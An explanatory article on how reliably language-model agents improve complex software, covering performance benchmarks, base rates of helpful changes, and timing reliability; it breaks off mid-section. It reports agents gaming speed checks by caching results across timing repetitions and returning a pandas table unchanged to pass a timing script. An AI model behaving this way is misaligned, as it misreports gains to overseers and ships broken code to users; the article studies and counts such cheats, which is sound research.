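# Whether language models can reliably improve complex software

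## What counts as improving software, and how often changes do

People who maintain software spend much of their time changing code that already works, whether to fix faults, add functions, or try to get the same results faster and with less memory. Large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and generate new text on request, can now write such changes too. Companies and researchers use them on large programs with many contributors, on the code that trains other models, and on the programs that run the models themselves. Whether the software ends up better is an empirical question, and a hard one, because most changes to working software do not improve it, whoever makes them, and the usual checks catch only some kinds of failure.

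### Changes, tests and agents

A change, or patch, is a set of edits to existing code that someone proposes as one unit. It may touch a single line or dozens of files. The base code is the software as it was before the change. Most projects have a test suite, a set of small programs that run parts of the software on known inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. A test for a sorting function might give it the numbers 3, 1, 2 and fail unless it returns 1, 2, 3. A change "passes" when every test succeeds. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, a contributor submits a change as a pull request (PR), a page with the edits, a description and a discussion thread. The project's maintainers then merge the change into the code or reject it. The project's history records changes as commits.

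An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, execute code and use the results in its next step. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is everything around the model that makes this possible: the standing instructions, the memory, the tools and the logic that controls the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides attempts at self-improvement into methods that update the model's parameters and methods that rewrite the harness but leave the model unchanged. A harness is ordinary software, so changes to it can help or harm, as with any other software.

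*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines one pull request from an agent called Devin to the scheduling application Cal.com. According to its description, the change cut the time a function took to compute time slots for hundreds of date ranges from about six seconds to about 70 milliseconds. The agent added a test that fails if the function takes longer than two seconds, and a maintainer suggested tightening the limit to one second. A colleague approved the change, which was merged 1.1 hours after the request opened, and nobody reported timing the function again.

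### Correct behaviour and measurable benefit

To improve software, a change must preserve correct behaviour and bring a measurable benefit. *Program transformation landscapes for automated program modification using Gin* (Petke, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines an improvement as a change that either fixes a bug or keeps the program's function while improving another property, such as speed, memory use or energy use.

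Tests can only partly establish that a program is correct. Establishing it fully would require a specification, a complete statement of what the program should do on every input, and projects seldom have one. A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and how much a pass shows depends on what the tests check. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to a small sorting program. When the tests checked only that the program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of the edited versions passed. When the tests checked the sorted output, roughly a quarter passed.

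Benefit, by contrast, is a quantity, and it can only be measured relative to the base code. The usual measure for running time is the speed-up, which is the base code's running time divided by the running time after the change, so a value above 1 means the code got faster. A slower version still passes every ordinary test if it returns the right answers. The time limit in the Cal.com test helps a little, because the old version, which took six seconds, fails it, but a version that took 1.9 seconds would pass just as one that took 0.07 seconds would.

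A single timing is also not enough to show that a change made a program faster. Qi and colleagues review earlier experiments showing that the order in which a build tool joins the pieces of a program can change its running time enough to turn an apparent gain into a loss. On rented cloud machines, the spread between repeated runs ranged from 0.03% of the average to over 100%, depending on the benchmark and the machine. A credible claim of a speed-up needs repeated runs of the same workload on both versions, under the same conditions.

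A regression occurs when a change breaks or slows something that worked well before. A single change can speed up one operation and cause a regression in another, so a claim of improvement means little without a stated measure and workload.

### Per proposal, per accepted change, and in total

The hit rate is the share of proposed changes that truly improve the software. An acceptance rule then determines which changes to keep, based on a test suite, a timing threshold, a maintainer's judgement, or some mixture. Keeping a change that does not improve true performance is a false acceptance (some papers say false commit). A good rule can make the share of accepted changes that help far higher than the hit rate. The total effect of many accepted changes also depends on how large the gains and losses are and on how the changes interact.

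People often quote a fourth figure, the merge rate, instead of these. In one count that Qi and colleagues cite, maintainers merged 73% of the pull requests that people submitted. That figure measures how often maintainers accepted changes, but not whether the changes improved the software.

### Base rates without language models

Random edits provide a baseline for how often a changed program still passes its tests. Schulte and colleagues made copies of 22 programs, 14 of them production projects, and made one random edit to each copy. They deleted, duplicated or swapped statements or machine instructions, only in code that the tests run. Of the edited versions, 36.8% passed every test, and the rate was at least 21.2% for every program. Weak tests cannot explain all of these passes. Sorting programs whose tests ran every line still averaged 26.7%, and when the researchers read 35 passing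 versions of bubble sort, a textbook sorting method, they found that all 35 sorted correctly.

Hardly any of those 35 were better. Twelve differed only in the blank space they printed, ten changed internal variables without consequence (a few of these may have saved a needless step), six did extra or redundant work, and one had lost an optimization. Patches also become much less likely to pass the tests as they combine more random edits. Across ten Java programs, Petke and colleagues found that 12–34% of single-statement edits passed, but only 2–6% of sequences of five did.

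The share of random edits that make a program faster is harder to measure. Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models*, applied conventional random edits to the busiest parts of one Java program as a comparison for model-written ones. Of 990 edits that moved, deleted or replaced statements, 71 (7%) passed the tests and cut the running time. Of 948 that inserted shortcuts such as an early return, 136 (14%) did. These rates are surprisingly high, but they don't reliably measure how often a single edit helps, because the search built on edits that had already made the program faster and a version's speed could come from one of those.

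*A Search for Improved Performance in Regular Expressions* (2017) gives a reason to expect few changes to improve software. A program in use is already mostly correct and close to the best among similar programs, because people have selected it for those qualities, so small changes tend to make it worse.

Even changes that people have thought through often fail to improve software. The best records come from online controlled experiments, or A/B tests, in which a company shows a new version of a website to randomly chosen users, shows the old version to the rest, and compares a measure such as clicks or purchases. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported results for ideas that had all passed internal review and been turned into working code. About a third improved the measure they were designed to improve, about a third made no difference, and about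 a third made things worse.

Kohavi and his co-authors acknowledge that the figure may be too low because teams may run experiments only when they are unsure. They think this bias is small, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and fewer than half succeeded there too. They also doubted that anyone can pick the winners beforehand. They offered a polo shirt to any colleague who could predict six of eight experiment results, with three possible answers each. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. The average was 2.3 correct, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing.

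The success rate falls where a product is already good. At Bing, Microsoft's well-optimized search engine, 80–90% of ideas failed, according to Kohavi (2014). Kohavi (2012) cites roughly 12,000 Google experiments in 2009, of which about 10% led to business changes. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) lists a Google failure rate as high as 96.1%, but cautions that such statistics cover only ideas that suit experiments. They also measure customer behaviour, so the exact numbers apply only loosely to work such as speeding up a database, though the decline as products mature probably applies better.

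In *An Exploratory Study of Performance Regression Introducing Code Changes*, Chen and Shang (2017) directly measured how often human changes made performance worse. They studied commits already merged into two Java projects: Hadoop, which processes large data sets, and RxJava, a library for event-driven programs. They ran the relevant tests 30 times per commit and recorded response time, processor use, memory use and disk traffic. At least one test got significantly worse on at least one measure in 243 of 1,126 Hadoop commits (22%) and 91 of 135 RxJava commits (67%). Response time got significantly worse in 93 Hadoop commits (8%) and in all 91 of those RxJava commits.

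Part of the gap between the projects comes from the method. Each RxJava commit was tested on 76 small benchmarks, and a conventional 5% significance test will flag about two of 76 as slower even when nothing has changed. The Hadoop commits averaged little more than one test each, so the Hadoop figures are the safer guide. Not all of these commits were mistakes. Some 72% of the affected Hadoop commits were bug fixes, and 70 of the 93 that slowed one test sped up another. A developer may gladly accept a delay of a few milliseconds in exchange for a correct answer. But deliberate optimizations can slow code down too. In a study that Qi and colleagues summarize, 16% of 98 JavaScript optimizations did so on at least one JavaScript engine.

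### What a check does to a low hit rate

Suppose that 3% of proposed changes help, about the rate in one logged run of automated search, and that the acceptance rule keeps 80% of the changes that help and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, 30 help, and the rule keeps 24 of them. It also keeps 48 or 49 of the other 970. Of the roughly 72 changes it keeps, 24 help, or 33%.

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. Write *h* for the hit rate, *a* for the share of good changes that the rule keeps and *b* for the share of the rest that it keeps. The share of kept changes that help is then

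*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*).

Thinking in odds is often easier. Multiplying the odds that a proposal is good, here 3 to 97, by *a*/*b*, here 16, gives odds of 48 to 97. Each later row of the table changes one number from the example in the top row.

| Proposals that help | Good changes kept | Other changes kept | Kept changes that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 5% | 33% |
| 3% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
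| 3% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 3% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 3% | 80% | 1% | 71% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 33% | 80% | 5% | 89% |

Accepting every good change would raise the share of accepted changes that are improvements only from 33% to 38%, while cutting false acceptances from 5% to 1% would raise it to 71%. When good changes are rare, rejecting bad ones matters far more than catching every good one. The hit rate, meaning the share of proposed changes that are improvements, matters just as much, and it can change. If it falls from 10% to 1% as the software approaches its limits, the same rule goes from being mostly right about the changes it accepts to being mostly wrong, and its output may not show the difference.

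*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies the same formula to website experiments. If 10% of changes are real improvements, and a test detects 80% of those but also mistakes 2.5% of useless changes for improvements, then 22% of announced wins are false. The share is much higher when samples are small. The paper examines a published test that reported a 337% rise in conversions (visitors who did what the site wanted), based on 12 conversions among 75 visitors compared with 3 among 82. An experiment that small had about a 3% chance of detecting a realistic improvement, and even assuming a generous success rate of 33%, the reported win had a 63% chance of being false. Berman (2021) estimated from real website tests that about one in five effects significant at the 5% level was truly null, mainly because about 70% of the tested changes had no effect.

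The total effect also depends on how much each change helps or harms the program. As an example, a program might receive the 24 good changes and 48 of the false acceptances, with effects on speed that multiply. If each good change makes the program 1% faster and the false acceptances don't affect its speed, the program ends up 27% faster, and the false acceptances have only wasted effort and added clutter. If each false acceptance instead slows the program by half a percent, which few timing checks would detect, the whole gain disappears.

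A program can accumulate clutter even when every change passes its tests. Schulte and colleagues applied random edits to a small sorting program one after another, keeping every version that still passed all its tests, until the surviving versions were 250 edits away from the original. The programs grew steadily longer unless the researchers also capped their length.

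## Benchmarks that compare models' speed-ups with experts'

To measure how often a model's changes help, researchers need software that can still be improved, and they need to know by how much. Open-source projects' histories provide both. Where a developer once made a library faster, researchers can restore the version from just before that change, ask a model to speed it up, and compare its speed-up with the developer's. Three benchmarks that first appeared in 2025, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, work this way. They use whole libraries with hundreds of files, whereas GPU kernel benchmarks, for example, time short routines that run on graphics processors.

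### From a past commit to a task

Each task includes the base code, a workload (a script that runs the slow operation), and a set of correctness tests. The developer's commit is the reference patch, and the score compares the model's speed-up with the developer's.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, made one of their tasks from pull request 50524 of pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. When comparing columns, the base code turned the results into general-purpose Python objects before packing them into a new column, which is slow. The researchers looked for pull requests that mentioned performance and did not change the project's tests, since an edited test often means the software now behaves differently. They ran the test suite to find tests that execute the edited lines. Then they wrote a workload by hand, ran it before and after the developer's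 edit, and kept the task only if the gain was more than twice the spread of repeated timings.

An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was given the old code and the workload and told to make the workload faster without breaking the tests. It had up to three hours and 100 actions. It found the right function and added a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast. The developer had made the workload 20.5 times as fast by avoiding the slow conversion. The speed-up ratio is 2.3 divided by 20.5, or about 0.11. If the agent's patch had broken a test, it would have scored 1/20.5, or about 0.05, the same as for leaving the code unchanged.

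Every reference patch in these benchmarks made the software measurably faster, because the researchers discarded commits that didn't. SWE-Perf started with 102,241 pull requests and ended with 140. A score therefore shows how well a model finds an improvement that is known to exist, usually with a hint about where the software is slow. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed on code that nobody has managed to speed up, or how often experts succeed when they try. If the benchmarks also included the experts' failed attempts, the gap between models and experts would be smaller.

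### GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102, from 10 projects | 140, from 9 projects | 498, from 9 projects |
| What the agent gets | The code, build instructions and one performance test | The code and the names of functions to speed up | The code and a slow workload |
| What the researchers time | Hidden tests of the same operation | The project's own tests | The same workload |
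| Check on correctness | Outputs must match | The project's own tests | The project's own tests |
| Score | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the expert's speed | Average cut in running time, allowing for noise | Harmonic mean of the speed-up ratios |

To build the benchmark in *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out commits that looked like optimizations and to write performance tests for them. They ran the tests on the code before and after each commit, kept the commits with clear gains, and then reviewed those by hand. In about 60% of the tasks, the expert edited code in a language other than Python, such as C. Code in these languages runs faster than Python but leaves more details to the programmer.

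To score a patch, they divide the running time with the expert's patch by the running time with the model's patch on each test. With *n* tests and results *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the overall figure is the harmonic mean,

*n* / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*ₙ).

The attempt succeeds if this figure is at least 0.95 and every output is correct. The harmonic mean prevents one very large speed-up from hiding a slowdown. If a patch makes one test ten times slower and another a thousand times faster, the geometric mean of the two speed-ups (the square root of their product) is a misleading 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2.

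*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) times the tests that each project already has. It runs each test 20 times on both the base code and the patched version and discards outliers. It then reduces the base code's times by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, until a statistical test no longer finds the patched version significantly faster. Each project test's score is the largest reduction that still leaves a significant difference. A patch that saves 15% might therefore score 12%, and a patch whose effect can't be distinguished from noise scores zero. This caution makes sense because the tests take only 0.28 seconds on average. They were also written to check results, so many of them may barely exercise the slow parts of a program.

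Ma and colleagues avoided that problem by writing a separate workload for every task, which took nearly 200 hours according to OpenHands (2026). They also asked a model to write workloads, but the expert's patch produced no significant speed-up on 47% of those. But their benchmark times the same script that the agent has seen, so a patch that helps only with that script's inputs can get full marks. GSO's hidden tests catch many such patches.

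The choice of score greatly affects how close the model appears to be to the expert. The pandas patch mentioned earlier sped up the workload 2.3 times, compared with 20.5 times for the expert's. It would fail under GSO's rule and gets 0.11 under SWE-fficiency's. In SWE-Perf's unit, the percentage cut in running time, the model saved 57% and the expert 95%, which makes the model look fairly close.

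### Scores at launch and since

When GSO came out in May 2025, no model succeeded on as many as 5% of tasks in a single attempt, and GPT-4o succeeded on none. Two of the models had ten attempts at each task and succeeded on about 15%. Most failures were working programs that ran too slowly. About 70% of the patches from Claude 4, the best model, gave correct outputs, but few came near the expert's speed. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini a written plan of the expert's solution, it still succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks, so knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty.

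A few early patches beat the expert's. In one task, the expert added a simple check, while o4-mini rewrote the code that reads image files so that it fetched only the essential information about each frame instead of decompressing every frame.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 became the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter update (2025). In November 2025, the GSO team added a detector for patches that cheat, for example by storing a result and replaying it in later timings (GSO release notes). *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score among the papers here, 39.2% after removing suspected cheats, using GPT-5.1 in a special workflow. The same model reached 19.6% in the ordinary OpenHands harness.

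On SWE-Perf, the experts' patches cut running time by 10.85% on average, while the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, cut it by 2.26%. Ten models that were given the relevant files and answered in a single response scored between 0.41% and 1.76%. The only newer figure is 0.031 (presumably 3.1%) for MiniMax M2.1, listed on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores. The developer reported that figure itself, and nobody has verified it.

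On SWE-fficiency, none of the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested reached 0.23 of the expert speed-up. The newest of the 15 date from late 2025. The breakdown of their patches gives a rather different impression from the headline score:

| Model | Fails tests | Slower than base code | Faster than base code, not than expert | Faster than expert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% | 0.225 |
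| GPT-5 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% | 0.024 |

GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half of the tasks but scored only 0.148, below Claude Opus 4.5, which beat the expert less often. This is because the score is a harmonic mean, which a few very low ratios dominate. The largest expert speed-up is about 249,000-fold, and the scoring rule gives a model that fails to improve that task a ratio of 0.001. If the model equalled the expert on all of the other 497 tasks, it would still score only 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. So "less than 0.23 of the expert speed-up" mostly reflects the tasks where the expert found a very large speed-up and the model missed it, rather than the result of a typical patch.

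In the table, 90% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches passed the tests and made the workload faster, as did 86% of GPT-5.2's and 54% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. These approximate hit rates are far above those for random edits, or for the website ideas that Kohavi and his colleagues tested at Microsoft. But each task came from code where an expert had already found a speed-up, and it included a script that reproduces the slowness. Any speed-up also counted, however small, so the rates are best read as an upper limit for ordinary work with the same models.

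The latest SWE-fficiency score is 0.348 for MiniMax M3, from a list LLM Stats updated in June 2026. It is also self-reported and unverified. All of these numbers depend on how steady the timings are. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audits all three benchmarks and questions whether their timings are steady.

### Memory, varied inputs and systems of many services

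A patch can make a program faster by using far more memory, or speed it up on large tables while slowing it down on small ones. Timing the program on a single workload reveals neither problem. For *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) collected 102 expert optimizations from three Python libraries and timed each one on a range of inputs, typically six combinations. They also recorded peak and time-averaged memory use. They counted a change only if it was at least twice as large as the measurement noise.

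By this standard the experts' patches changed running time measurably on 93.1% of tasks and peak memory on 70.6%. The agents did much worse:

| Model, as an agent | Passes tests | Measurable effect on time | Average speed-up where measurable | Measurable effect on peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 1.18 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 25.29 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | 1.29 | none |

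Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure of 25 comes from a few extreme cases, which can raise the result this much because the benchmark uses an ordinary average across tasks. A measurable effect can also be a slowdown. When GPT-5.2 was given the right files and had to write its patch in one go, it had a measurable effect on four tasks, with an average "speed-up" of 0.69.

GPT-5.2 made 86% of SWE-fficiency workloads faster but had a measurable effect on at most 15% of SWE-Opt tasks. The two studies used different tasks and harnesses, SWE-Opt's agents had half as many steps, and its noise filter removes small gains that SWE-fficiency counts. The most important difference is probably that SWE-Opt's agents never saw the performance tests. They had a description of the function and the relevant inputs, and would have had to write their own workload to check whether a change helped. If this explains the gap,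 how often a model speeds up code depends heavily on whether someone gives it a good way to measure performance.

Larger systems make measurement harder still. Many online services consist of microservices, small programs that run separately and call one another over a network, so a slow response may come from any of them or from the way they interact. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark for such systems. The researchers first searched more than 10,000 commits in 12 open-source systems for past fixes to reuse, but found only 15 that were clearly about performance across services. So they created 65 slowed-down systems by adding known design faults to seven working applications. One such fault makes a service send many small requests where a single larger one would do.

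They score an attempt by the share of the lost speed that the agent wins back:

100 × (*D* − *O*) / (*D* − *R*).

Here *D* is the average response time of the slowed-down system, *O* is the time after the agent's changes, and *R* is the time of the healthy original. Scores can't go below 0 or above 100. An agent gets zero if it breaks a test or gains speed by a forbidden shortcut, such as switching off security checks. In one banking application, the faults raised the response time from 9.22 to 13.81 milliseconds. An agent found the extra services the researchers had added, merged them back and reached 9.04 milliseconds, for a score of 100.

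The researchers combined three harnesses with three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and ran each of the nine configurations three times on every system, for a total of 1,755 runs. The best configuration, GLM-5.2 in OpenHands, averaged 42.0 and the worst 23.4. Only 44% of runs made the system faster within the rules, and 17% restored it fully. Scores also varied a lot by chance. For example, one configuration scored 46.6, 34.8 and 39.3 in its three runs over the same 65 systems.

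The faults are planted, so the benchmark tests repair more than improving software that has no such faults. This should make the task easier, because a speed-up is always possible and the researchers made sure that each fault alone slowed the system by at least 20%. A hit rate of 44% is low under these conditions.

### How attempts fail

The most common problem is that models miss the bottleneck, the part of a program that limits its overall speed. Speeding up anything else barely helps. In the SWE-fficiency tasks, more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the model never edited, even though the model edited the same files more than half of the time. In the microservice benchmark, nearly half of the 982 runs that scored zero passed every check but made nothing faster.

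In one of those runs, an agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to speed up a media application with 13 services. It sensibly merged seven separate requests into one, but it left alone five cache reads behind a lock that lets only one request through at a time, because it judged them to be fast. Each read was fast, but with many users at once the requests queued at the lock, and this was the fault that had made the application 141 times slower. The response time stayed at about six seconds. The agent had worked only from the code, and the queue appears only under load.

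The second type of failure is the superficial fix. When asked to speed up Pillow, an image library, a Claude 3.5 agent added a setting that makes the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) optimize more aggressively. Pillow already uses optimized builds by default, so the edit had no effect. Agents also tend to stop early. In GSO, 75% of attempts with a budget of 200 or more steps ended before step 100, and Ma and colleagues found that agents often settled for the first measurable gain.

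Some agents avoid low-level code even when the speed-up depends on changing it. NumPy, a numerical computing library, has a Python interface to a core written largely in C. In a GSO task about NumPy's `subtract.at` function, o4-mini read through the relevant C files but left them unchanged. It tried to override the function in Python instead, where it could not make the deeper change the task needed. With ten attempts per task, o4-mini succeeded on 21.4% of the tasks that experts had solved in Python alone, but on only 4.0% of the rest. Claude 3.5 did edit C code in Pillow, but it introduced a memory error that crashed the program.

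Finally, some patches break the software. The pandas operation `groupby.apply` splits a table into groups and applies a function to each. Ma and colleagues found that some agents sped it up by returning the table unchanged, which worked for the timing script but gave other users wrong results. The share of patches that failed tests ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for GPT-5 mini. The tests miss some errors, so the true share of broken patches is probably higher. Tests can also let wrong patches through in bug-fixing benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

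### What a profiler changes

A profiler shows where a program spends its time. Agents can run one, but they often don't, or they use Python's built-in profiler, which doesn't show where time is spent inside code written in C. Deng and colleagues built PerfAgent to supply this information. Before the agent starts, PerfAgent runs the workload under a profiler that records 100 times a second which Python or C function is running, and a language model condenses the records into a short summary. When the agent submits a patch, PerfAgent runs the tests that the patch could affect, profiles the new version, and returns the results to the agent for another attempt. After up to five submissions, PerfAgent keeps the fastest correct patch.

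In a GSO task about `numpy.char.replace`, which replaces text in arrays, GPT-5.1's first two patches added shortcuts and reached speed-ups of 1.40 and 2.36. The profiler showed that most of the time was still spent creating a separate object for every element, which no shortcut at that level could remove. The agent then wrote a dedicated routine in C and reached 5.56. The next profile showed repeated scans for the length of each string, and removing them raised the speed-up to 5.87. A fifth patch was slightly slower, so the system kept the fourth. The ordinary OpenHands agent had stopped at its first shortcut.

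Deng and colleagues also switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. All the runs below used GPT-5.1. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, which they scored by GSO's rule. The figures for matching the expert exclude suspected cheats.

| Setup | GSO: matches expert | GSO, low-level tasks only | SWE-fficiency-Lite: matches expert | SWE-fficiency-Lite: passes tests |
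|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, one submission | 19.6% | 11.7% | 26% | 82% |
| Repeated submissions, timings only | 29.4% | 18.3% | 46% | 80% |
| … with tests | 20.6% | 10.0% | 46% | 93% |
| … with profiler | 34.4% | 25.0% | 57% | 83% |
| … with both (PerfAgent) | 39.2% | 31.7% | 74% | 90% |

The profiler mainly helps when models target the wrong bottleneck or avoid low-level code. Nobody counted wrong bottlenecks directly, but success on the 60 GSO tasks that need low-level code is a fair proxy. Adding the profiler to repeated submissions raised the number solved from 11 to 15, which could easily be chance. Adding it to a version that already had test feedback raised the number from 6 to 19. That gain is hard to dismiss as chance, though part of it comes from the surprisingly poor result with tests alone. PerfAgent also edited low-level code in 48% of GSO tasks, compared with 31% for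 OpenHands, but that comparison covers the whole system, not just the profiler.

Repeated submissions seem to be mostly what reduces superficial fixes. With timings as the only feedback, the share of GSO tasks with a speed-up of at least 1.2 rose from 46.1% to 67.6%, and the profiler added only three points. Some of the first increase may come from the switch to a different underlying harness. Test feedback reduced broken behaviour. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, it raised the share of patches that passed from 80% to 93%, while the profiler raised it only to 83%.

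Feedback on speed also gives an agent a reason to cheat. An early version of the system timed many repetitions of the same workload. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, 18 patches appeared to match the expert's speed-up but failed the check for cheating, and 14 of these stored results from one repetition to use in the next. When the researchers timed only the first repetition, the number of suspected cheats fell to three.

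Extra attempts alone don't explain PerfAgent's results. Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times per task and used the benchmark's hidden tests, which real users don't have, to pick the best patch. This scored 26.5% on GSO at $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent scored 39.2% at $2.88. An agent that was told how to use a profiler also did worse than PerfAgent, scoring 44% on SWE-fficiency-Lite and 16.7% on GSO, slightly below the ordinary agent's GSO score.

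The benefit depends on the model. Kimi K2, an open-source model, often missed what mattered in the profiles, and its GSO score rose only from 3.9% to 5.9%. In the microservice benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave one of their nine configurations a profiling tool, and its average rose from 39.4 to 47.7, higher than any configuration without the tool. That was a single run, and the scores fell on two of the seven applications. On 55 of GSO's 102 tasks, neither PerfAgent nor OpenHands matched the expert, even with GPT-5.1.

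## Re-measuring the claimed speed-ups

The scores in the previous section all depend on timings, which are easy to get wrong. In 2026, several groups repeated such measurements under stricter conditions, on patches by both experts and models. Some gains held up well, but many shrank or disappeared.

### Why running times vary

A program rarely takes exactly the same time to run twice, even on the same machine. The operating system may interrupt it to run a background task, other programs compete with it for main memory, and chips change their clock speed with load. A run is also faster if its data are already in the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that they once withdrew a genuine speed-up because their timing script let the graphics processor idle between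 runs, which lowered its clock speed. *KernelZero* (2026) runs only one candidate program on each graphics processor, because programs that share one can slow each other down or run out of memory.

Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, control for most of this. In each of ten rounds they time the base code, the changed version and the base code again, so that slow drift in the machine affects all three alike. They reserve processor cores for the workload and do warm-up runs first. Comparing the two base timings shows how much timings can differ when the code hasn't changed. They dropped one case where the difference exceeded 5%, and in the others the ratio of the two timings stayed between 0.965 and 1.009. They call a change faster only if it cuts the median time by at least 5% and all its runs are faster than every run of the base code. If a change had no effect,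 ten independent runs would all be faster than ten others about once in 185,000 comparisons. Sarıkayak and colleagues instead repeat each timing until the estimate is precise enough.

*Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-timed 1,538 small programming tasks from four benchmarks. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that is supposed to be faster. Two of the benchmarks had timed each solution only once. When each solution was run 30 times, 94 of the supposedly faster ones (6%) were significantly faster. A test at the 5% level could flag up to 77 by chance.

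Le and colleagues then read 308 of the pairs that showed no significant difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" code contained no meaningful improvement; one solution had only reordered its conditions. The other 209 contained a plausible improvement, but the test inputs were too light to reveal it because they barely ran the changed code. When language models wrote heavier tests, about a quarter of 1,345 such tasks showed a significant gain.

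### Replaying the experts' patches

Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of check to GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They replayed all 740 expert patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for twelve replays per patch. Two of the types have Intel processors and two have AMD, and Google introduced them between 2019 and 2025.

They then applied each benchmark's original rule for admitting a task. GSO requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 on every selected test, or 1.1 for some tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires a gain of more than twice the spread of the timings.

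| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran properly in all replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than base code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Typical spread across replays (percentage points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Meeting the rule in all twelve replays is hard even for a reliable patch. If the replays were independent, a patch with a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all twelve only 54% of the time. GSO's rule is especially hard to meet repeatedly, because a task is disqualified if the speed-up on a single test falls from 1.21 to 1.19. That probably explains much of the drop from 91 to 39, since the typical GSO patch still halves the running time. Most GSO tasks and nearly all SWE-fficiency tasks therefore contain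 real improvements, even if their exact size depends on the machine.

SWE-Perf's timings were steadier than those of the other two benchmarks, but the experts' gains are so small that slight shifts in timing can hide them. For 101 of the 138 patches that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero. SWE-Perf times the projects' own tests, which may barely run the improved code. Its conservative scoring lowers the figures a little further.

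Selection probably contributed as well. Some patches will have cleared the 5% threshold by luck, and their gains would tend to shrink when measured again. SWE-Perf reported an average cut in runtime of 10.85% for the experts' patches, while the median in the replays is almost exactly zero. These figures can both be right, since a few large gains can raise an average, but most SWE-Perf tasks have no dependable expert gain for a model to match, which makes the agents' scores hard to interpret.

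Ma and colleagues report that SWE-fficiency scores vary by less than 0.5% between runs on one fixed machine. That can be true even though 28 of their expert patches failed to beat the base code in at least one of the audit's replays, because steady timing on one machine does not show that a gain will carry over to a different processor. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a later benchmark that times complete applications, includes a timing calibration and a sensitivity analysis of its scores to address the problems the audit raised.

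### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

One failure can greatly lower a model's score under SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and model A matches the expert on nine but reaches only a hundredth of the expert's speed-up on the tenth. Its score is 10 / (9 + 100), or 0.09. Model B reaches half of the expert's speed-up on every task and scores 0.5. Even if model A were ten times as fast as the expert on its nine good tasks, its score would rise only to 10 / (0.9 + 100), or 0.10. GSO counts the tasks where a model roughly matches the expert, so it would give model A 90% and model B 0%.

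The harmonic mean is a sensible way to compare total running times. If each of the ten workloads took one second with the expert's patch, all ten would take 10 seconds with the expert's patches and 109 seconds with model A's, and the score is 10 divided by 109. Someone who really had this mix of work would care a lot about the one bad task.

Real submissions show the same imbalance. Chen and colleagues found that a submission's ten worst tasks, out of SWE-fficiency's 498, account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for a third of the weight. Without that task, the model's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

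To see how much this matters, they raised SWE-fficiency's minimum ratio for a task from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no single failure could dominate the score. The table shows the eight submissions on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, ordered by adjusted score.

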